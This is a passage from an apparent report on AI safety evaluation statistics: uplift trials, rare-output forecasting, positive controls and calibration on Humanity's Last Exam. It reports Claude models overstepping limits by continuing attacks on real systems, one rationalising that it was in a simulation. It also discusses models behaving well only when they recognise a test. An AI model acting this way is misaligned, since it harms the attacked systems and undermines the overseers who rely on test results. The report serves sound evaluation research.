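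Hong and colleagues calculate from the internet group's success rate that the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% to detect a tripling. It would have needed roughly 440 people per group to have 90% power to detect a doubling. The tasks were much harder for novices than expert advice and pilot tests had suggested, which removed most of the trial's power to detect a difference between the groups.

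Outcomes further from the floor were more informative:

- In the cell-culture task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025).
- Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. A larger share of the model group completed 21 of them. The exception was the final step of the DNA-assembly task.
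- A Bayesian model that combined all five tasks estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

These results make some benefit more likely than not, but they are weaker than they look. The 22 steps are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has already completed the earlier ones. Hong and colleagues also chose the combined analysis after seeing how few people had finished. That analysis estimated a ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence, where the observed ratio was 0.79. The core sequence had only nine successes, so most of the information behind that estimate must come from the other results.

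Language models may still help novices in a laboratory, because the trial's upper limit of 2.62 on a typical task leaves room for a large effect. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and 40% of the people with access to them never uploaded an image for help. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. But even if novices completed more single tasks, that wouldn't show that they could set up a laboratory and carry out a whole project, which the trial didn't test.

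A low success rate doesn't always prevent a clear result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5% to over 17%, an effect large enough to distinguish from noise. The study describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.4. This result doesn't conflict with that of the laboratory trial, which tested manual skills that the computer-based tasks didn't require.

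### Forecasting the worst of many queries

Developers can't test a model on every query it will receive, but they can get more information from each query they do test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each query's *elicitation probability*, which is the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour. In a pass-or-fail test, two queries that both get a safe answer count the same, even if one has an elicitation probability of one in a thousand and the other one in a billion.

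Their aim is to predict the highest elicitation probability among *n* future queries from a much smaller sample of *m*. The method has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability *p* of each of the *m* queries.
2. Convert it to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Fit a straight line.
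4. Extend the line to a share of 1/*n* and convert the score back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums and minimums. For a broad class of distributions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three standard patterns. Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel distribution, which implies that

−ln(highest probability among *n* queries) ≈ *Cn*^(−*c*),

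where *C* and *c* are positive constants.

Suppose the highest elicitation probability is one in a million among 100 queries and one in 10,000 among 1,000 queries. The negative natural logarithm of that probability has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, the highest probability will be 0.2% among 10,000 queries and 1.7% among 100,000.

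Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability that a model would output a specific text or keyword. The table gives their average errors as multiples, converted from a logarithmic scale. The last column gives the errors of a simpler method, which fits a log-normal curve to the whole sample rather than to its highest values.

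| What they forecast | Typical error | Typical error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Share of queries above a set probability, from 1,000 queries | 6-fold | 11,000-fold |
| Chance of at least one bad output, from 1,000 queries | 20-fold | 320-fold |

For the highest probability, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. A typical error of 50-fold means that the other 28% must have been off by at least 3,000-fold on average. Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. Underestimates matter more because they would lead a developer to release a model that is riskier than it seems.

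In a smaller experiment, they sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. The typical error was only about 1.5-fold, but the worst queries probably had high elicitation probabilities, which leaves less room for large errors. Three quarters of the time, the method correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

All of these forecasts extend to at most 1,000 times as many queries as the sample, and the sampled and forecast queries come from the same source. A real deployment may involve billions of queries, and people who want to misuse a model change their requests when the first ones fail. Jones and colleagues did not test how accurate the forecasts are when the queries change in this way.

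### Making rare outputs common enough to measure

Measuring the elicitation probability is itself expensive when harmful answers are rare. If a query produces one in 10,000 attempts, 500 attempts will find none 95% of the time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use *importance sampling* instead. They alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers often. They then weight each harmful answer by

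(probability under the original model) / (probability under the unsafe version).

Suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful answer half the time, and each of these answers is 5,000 times less likely under the original model. 500 attempts will produce about 250 harmful answers, each with a weight of 1/5,000. The original model's estimated rate of harmful answers is therefore (250 / 5,000) / 500, or one in 10,000.

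On a set of 313 harmful requests, Angell and colleagues found that these estimates generally agreed with direct sampling of 10,000 answers and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The comparison leaves out requests for which direct sampling found nothing, so it doesn't test the lowest estimates, some of which are below one in a billion.

The direct samples also show how much a single answer can miss. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most probable answer to each request, another language model judged 1.6% of the answers harmful. With 10,000 samples per request, the judge flagged at least one answer as harmful for 74.0% of requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 on average, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests even if every answer were safe.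 Without a check of the flagged answers, the 74.0% is therefore better read as the share of requests with a flagged answer than as the share with a harmful one.

Small changes in wording greatly changed the chance of a harmful answer. Phi-4's estimated chance of giving one was about five in a trillion for one request and 0.15% for a rewritten version. Angell and colleagues then used 30% of 7,725 rewritten requests to predict the worst cases among the rest, and the predictions were close. However, the rewrites came from only 309 originals, so a random split would put versions of nearly every original in both groups. Predicting responses to entirely new requests would be harder. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators often don't have.

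Other researchers are adapting methods from physics and engineering. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) draws on statistical physics. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) split a rare event into a chain of more common ones, much as the milestone method splits agents' tasks. They use this to estimate probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They test the method on very small models, and the rare event is a particular word fragment becoming the most likely output.

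Some estimation methods return exactly zero when they find no examples, and common error measures are undefined at zero. Parulekar and Liu's most useful contribution to safety testing is a measure that gives such an estimate a large but finite penalty and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. Their own estimation method often did best when both errors counted about equally, but an older method that tends to overestimate could do better when underestimates counted much more.

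### Positive controls

A test that finds no bad behaviour is more convincing if it has found some before. A *positive control* is a case in which the evaluators know the behaviour is present. Like a null agent in a capability test, a positive control in a safety test shows what result to expect when the answer is known.

The simplest control is to plant transcripts of misbehaviour among the ordinary ones and count how many the detector flags. If it flags 45 of 50, its sensitivity is probably at least 79%, and no flags in 300 real runs would give an upper limit of about 1.3% on the rate of misbehaviour. If it flags only 10 of 50, its sensitivity could be as low as 11%, and the limit rises to about 9%.

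Planted transcripts test only the detector. Evaluators also need to run a model known to misbehave, to find out whether the scenarios give a model any reason or opportunity to do so. A model altered as Angell and colleagues describe could serve this purpose. AISI already has an accidental control from its two simulated networks, where Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. If a new model took none in 43 runs under the same conditions, we could be fairly sure that the result wasn't due to a lack of reason or opportunity to misbehave. But AISI is tightening its restrictions on internet access, so it would need to run the control again under the new conditions.

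A control can still give false reassurance if the planted behaviour is too obvious. A detector that catches every blatant lie in the control transcripts may miss a carefully worded half-truth, so controls should vary in how hard they are to detect.

### When a model recognises the test

A model might behave well in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose it recognises a share *q* of the tests and always behaves well in those. Then only the other tests give evidence about how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real.

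| Share of tests recognised | Informative runs out of 300 | Upper limit after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 300 | 1.0% |
| 50% | 150 | 2.0% |
| 90% | 30 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 3 | 63% |

If the model recognises every test, the runs set no upper limit on how often it would behave unsafely outside tests. Evaluators can look for signs of recognition in the model's written reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

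Believing that it is in a simulation can also make a model behave worse, because it may see no harm in an attack. The three Claude models in Anthropic's incidents reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. According to Help Net Security, Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached real systems and carried on. Mythos 5 noted that its actions would be a real attack, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. An unreleased research model concluded that the target was real and stopped, although Anthropic said that even this model had gone too far.

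In AISI's test, too, it is unclear how far the agents believed the scenario was fictional. If they did, the 8.2% could overstate how often they would act this way when they knew real people were involved. A low rate in a different test could just as easily be an underestimate, so evaluators can't correct for a model recognising a test unless they know which way that changes its behaviour.

An ordinary positive control, a model that misbehaves openly, can't show whether a safety test is realistic enough, because such a model will fail even an unrealistic test. A more demanding control would be a model trained to misbehave only when it detects no sign of a test. If that model passes, the test can't distinguish a safe model from one that behaves well only while it is being tested.

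## Confidence calibration when accuracy is low

A model that gets 97% of its answers wrong could still be useful if its confidence showed which answers to trust. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) therefore reports each model's calibration error alongside its accuracy. Calibration here refers to the model's confidence, not to tying scores to human results.

### How to calculate calibration error

The HLE prompt asks for an explanation, an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. To calculate the error, evaluators sort the answers by confidence, divide them into bins, and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The *root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error* is

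√[Σ (*n*ᵢ/*N*)(*c*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ)²],

where bin *i* holds *n*ᵢ of the *N* answers and has an average confidence of *c*ᵢ and an accuracy of *a*ᵢ. Here is a made-up example with 1,000 answers:

| Answers in bin | Average confidence | Correct answers | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 95% | 21 (3%) | 92 |
| 200 | 80% | 6 (3%) | 77 |
| 100 | 40% | 3 (3%) | 37 |

The calibration error of 85 points is close to the average confidence of 86.5% because nearly every answer is wrong, which makes the gap between confidence and accuracy almost as large as the confidence. For example, a model with a stated confidence of 90% on every answer and an accuracy of 3% has a calibration error of 87 points.

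A model's calibration error can rise when it doesn't state its confidence. The grading model extracts each confidence from the response, and Phan and colleagues instruct it to record 100% if it finds none. Suppose a model is right 3% of the time and states 50% confidence on most answers, but gives none on a tenth of them. Its calibration error will be 54 points instead of 47.

A model's stated confidence can also differ from the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces OpenAI's charts of the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to the options in multiple-choice questions. Those probabilities closely matched the model's accuracy before reinforcement learning, but less closely afterwards. HLE's calibration results cover only stated confidence, so a model with a high calibration error may still assign informative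 probabilities.

### Results on Humanity's Last Exam

The calibration error is never smaller than the difference between a model's average confidence and its accuracy, so average confidence can be at most the accuracy plus the error. The last column below shows this upper limit. The launch results come from Phan and colleagues, and the later ones from their leaderboard.

| Model | Date | Accuracy | Calibration error | Upper limit on average confidence |
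|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Launch | 2.7% | 89 | 92% |
| Grok 2 | Launch | 3.0% | 87 | 90% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Launch | 4.1% | 84 | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Launch | 4.6% | 88 | 93% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Launch | 6.6% | 82 | 89% |
| o1 | Launch | 8.0% | 83 | 91% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | Launch | 8.5% | 73 | 82% |
| o3-mini, high setting (text questions only) | Launch | 13.4% | 80 | 93% |
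| Kimi K2.5 | May 2026 | 24.4% | 67 | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | May 2026 | 36.2% | 47 | 83% |
| Muse Spark | May 2026 | 40.6% | 50 | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | May 2026 | 44.3% | 38 | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | May 2026 | 46.4% | 51 | 97% |

There is also a lower limit. For GPT-4o, the average squared gap is 0.89², or 0.79. A gap between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its square, so the average gap must be at least 79 points, and the average confidence at least 82%. (This assumes that no bin was underconfident.)

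Calibration error can fall because accuracy rises, even if a model's stated confidence doesn't change. A model that always states 90% confidence has a calibration error of 87 points at 3% accuracy, 60 at 30% and 30 at 60%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's calibration error is 38 points lower than GPT-4o's, but its accuracy is 44 points higher, which alone could explain the difference.

Higher accuracy doesn't always bring a lower calibration error. Claude Opus 4.6 had an accuracy of 34.4% and a calibration error of 46 on Phan and colleagues' leaderboard in February 2026, almost the same error as Opus 4.7 at a slightly higher accuracy.

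Reported confidence is much lower for some models. By November 2026, the highest accuracy on Phan and colleagues' leaderboard was 54.8%, with a calibration error of 39. An entry with 46.5% accuracy had an error of only 20, so its average confidence was at most 67%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had almost the same accuracy, but its average confidence was at least 72%, by the same reasoning as for GPT-4o. Calibration error also differed widely at similar accuracy in August 2025, when one entry on the leaderboard had an accuracy of 21.6% and an error of 72, and another had an accuracy of 20.3% and an error of 34.

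Changes to the benchmark can affect calibration error too. The September 2026 version of HLE-Rolling, an updated edition of HLE, replaced some easy questions with harder ones. If a model's confidence stays the same on the harder questions, its calibration error will rise as its accuracy falls.

### The Brier score and its three parts

The *Brier score*, introduced earlier for multiple-choice options, can also evaluate a model's confidence in its own answers. For each answer, evaluators square the difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if wrong). The score is the average of these squares, so lower is better.

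If all the answers in a bin have the same confidence, the score splits exactly into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

- *Reliability* is the square of the RMS calibration error. Despite its name, lower is better.
- *Resolution* is Σ (*n*ᵢ/*N*)(*a*ᵢ − *a*)², where *a* is the overall accuracy. It is high if answers at some confidence levels are right much more often than answers at others. "Resolution" here means separating a model's right answers from its wrong ones, and has nothing to do with the smallest difference in ability that a benchmark can detect.
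- *Uncertainty* is *a*(1 − *a*), which depends only on the accuracy.

The table compares four made-up models that each answer 75 of 2,500 questions correctly, an accuracy of 3%. The last two each answer 51 of the same 100 questions correctly, and 24 of the other 2,400.

| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3% | 0 | 0 | 0.029 |
| Always 90% | 87 | 0 | 0.786 |
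| 51% on the 100 questions, 1% on the rest | 0 | 0.0096 | 0.020 |
| 99% on the 100 questions, 90% on the rest | 88 | 0.0096 | 0.789 |

The first model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user choose which answers to trust. The fourth has the worst calibration, yet about half of its 100 most confident answers are correct. Someone who looked only at calibration error would prefer the first model.

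The Brier score doesn't solve this problem near the floor. The fourth model gets a slightly worse score than the second, whose confidence contains no information. At 3% accuracy, resolution can lower the score by at most 0.029, while poor reliability can add more than 0.9.

### Measuring discrimination with few correct answers

Evaluators can avoid this by separately reporting discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A common measure is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. The AUROC is 50% for the first two models in the table and 83% for the last two.

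A useful report would give the AUROC next to the calibration error, because poor discrimination and poor calibration can need different remedies. If a model discriminates well but is overconfident, a developer can use labelled answers to convert its stated confidence into realistic probabilities. If its AUROC is 50%, no such conversion can show which answers are right. HLE's leaderboard reports no measure of discrimination, so we can't tell whether the entry with a calibration error of 20 separates its right and wrong answers any better than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview does.

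Discrimination is hard to measure near the floor because it depends on comparing right answers with wrong ones, and there are very few right answers. If a model's confidence contains no information about which answers are right, its AUROC will fall between about 43% and 57% in 95% of tests with 75 right answers out of 2,500. With four right answers out of 120, the range is about 21% to 79%. An AUROC of 75% would be good evidence of discrimination in the first case and very weak evidence in the second.

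Lucky guesses also lower the measured AUROC. Suppose a model's AUROC is 90% when evaluators count only the right answers it knew. If half of its right answers were lucky guesses, made with no more confidence than its wrong answers, the measured AUROC would fall to 70%.

### Does calibration error measure hallucination?

A model *hallucinates* when it produces a plausible falsehood instead of admitting uncertainty. Phan and colleagues treat launch calibration errors above 80%, combined with accuracy below 10%, as strong evidence of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues object that calibration error isn't a proper measure of it, because it only shows how well a model estimates the chance that an answer it has already given is right. They give two counterexamples:

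- A model that always answers wrongly and always states 0% confidence hallucinates on every question, but its calibration error is zero.
- A model that always answers correctly and always states 0% confidence never hallucinates, but its calibration error is 100%.

The counterexamples show that calibration error and hallucination are different things. But the second counterexample can't explain HLE's launch results, because it requires high accuracy. If a model is right only 3% of the time, underconfidence alone can produce an error of at most about 17 points, which happens when the model states 0% confidence in every answer and all its right answers fall into one bin. An error of 89 points must therefore come mostly from high confidence in wrong answers.

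The first counterexample matters more near the floor, because a model could get a low calibration error by attaching low confidence to every false answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that withholding such answers is often better, since some users ignore low-confidence warnings. A high calibration error on HLE is good evidence that users shouldn't take a model's stated confidence at face value, but a low one doesn't show that the model avoids making false claims.

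HLE's format also encourages wrong answers. The prompt asks for an answer to every question, and the accuracy score gives no credit for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found the same lack of credit in nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs

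*t*/(1 − *t*) points.

Answering has a positive expected score only if the chance of being right, *p*, is greater than the threshold *t*. With a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer loses one point. A model that answers all 2,500 questions and gets 75 right would score 75 − 2,425 = −2,350. The third model in the Brier table would answer only the 100 questions on which it states 51%, and would score 51 − 49 = 2. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, and the third model should answer nothing.

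This rule penalises false answers that a model should have withheld, but it would not remove the floor effect. A null agent that always answers "I don't know" scores zero, and so would a cautious model that could answer a few questions correctly but abstains on all of them because it can't identify which ones.

### How filtering selects confident errors

HLE's organisers kept questions that leading models had failed, and this exaggerates overconfidence. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model attempts 1,000 candidate questions, and the organisers keep only those it gets wrong. Its accuracy on the kept questions is zero, so any confidence it expressed in those answers counts as overconfidence.

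| Stated confidence | Candidate questions | Right, so removed | Wrong, so kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 400 | 360 | 40 |
| 50% | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| 10% | 200 | 20 | 180 |

The model's calibration error on all 1,000 candidate questions is zero. If it repeats its answers and confidence on the 420 that remain after filtering, its accuracy will be 0% and its calibration error 45 points. Errors made at 90% confidence rise from 4% of the candidates to almost 10% of the benchmark. The model's 90% confidence matched its accuracy on the original questions, but it cannot detect that the filter has removed the 360 it got right at that confidence level.

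Selection probably doesn't explain most of the overconfidence at HLE's launch. A well-calibrated model that stated 90% confidence on every candidate question would have failed only 10% of them. But more than 70,000 logged attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed the filter, or roughly 19%. This suggests that models with an average confidence around 90% were overconfident before the filter too. The check is rough because contributors could revise a question and try again, and the questions that reached the final benchmark may differ from the rest.

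Another check is to compare the four models that the organisers used in the filter with the four that they didn't. The models outside the filter had an average calibration error of 80.5 points, compared with 86 for those in it. They were also three points more accurate on average, which could explain about half of the difference. The filter may still have affected both groups, since different models can make the same confident mistakes.

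Wrong answer keys add to the problem, because a model can be confident and right but marked wrong. Zhai and colleagues found a strong association between models' confidence and errors in the question or its reference answer, so they warn that an apparent calibration error may reflect faults in the benchmark. Correcting these errors raised models' accuracy on the affected questions by an average of 30 to 40 percentage points. If a model's average confidence stayed the same and still exceeded its accuracy, the gap between the two would shrink by as much as its accuracy rose.

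The effect must have been smaller for GPT-4o at launch. Experts dispute the answers to 15.4% of the public questions. Even if the model had been right on all of those questions, its accuracy would have risen only to about 18%, far below its average confidence of at least 82%.

To measure overconfidence without this selection, benchmark designers could record each model's confidence on all the candidate questions before removing any. They could then report the calibration error for both the full pool and the final benchmark. The full pool would also contain more correct answers, which would make the AUROC estimate more precise.
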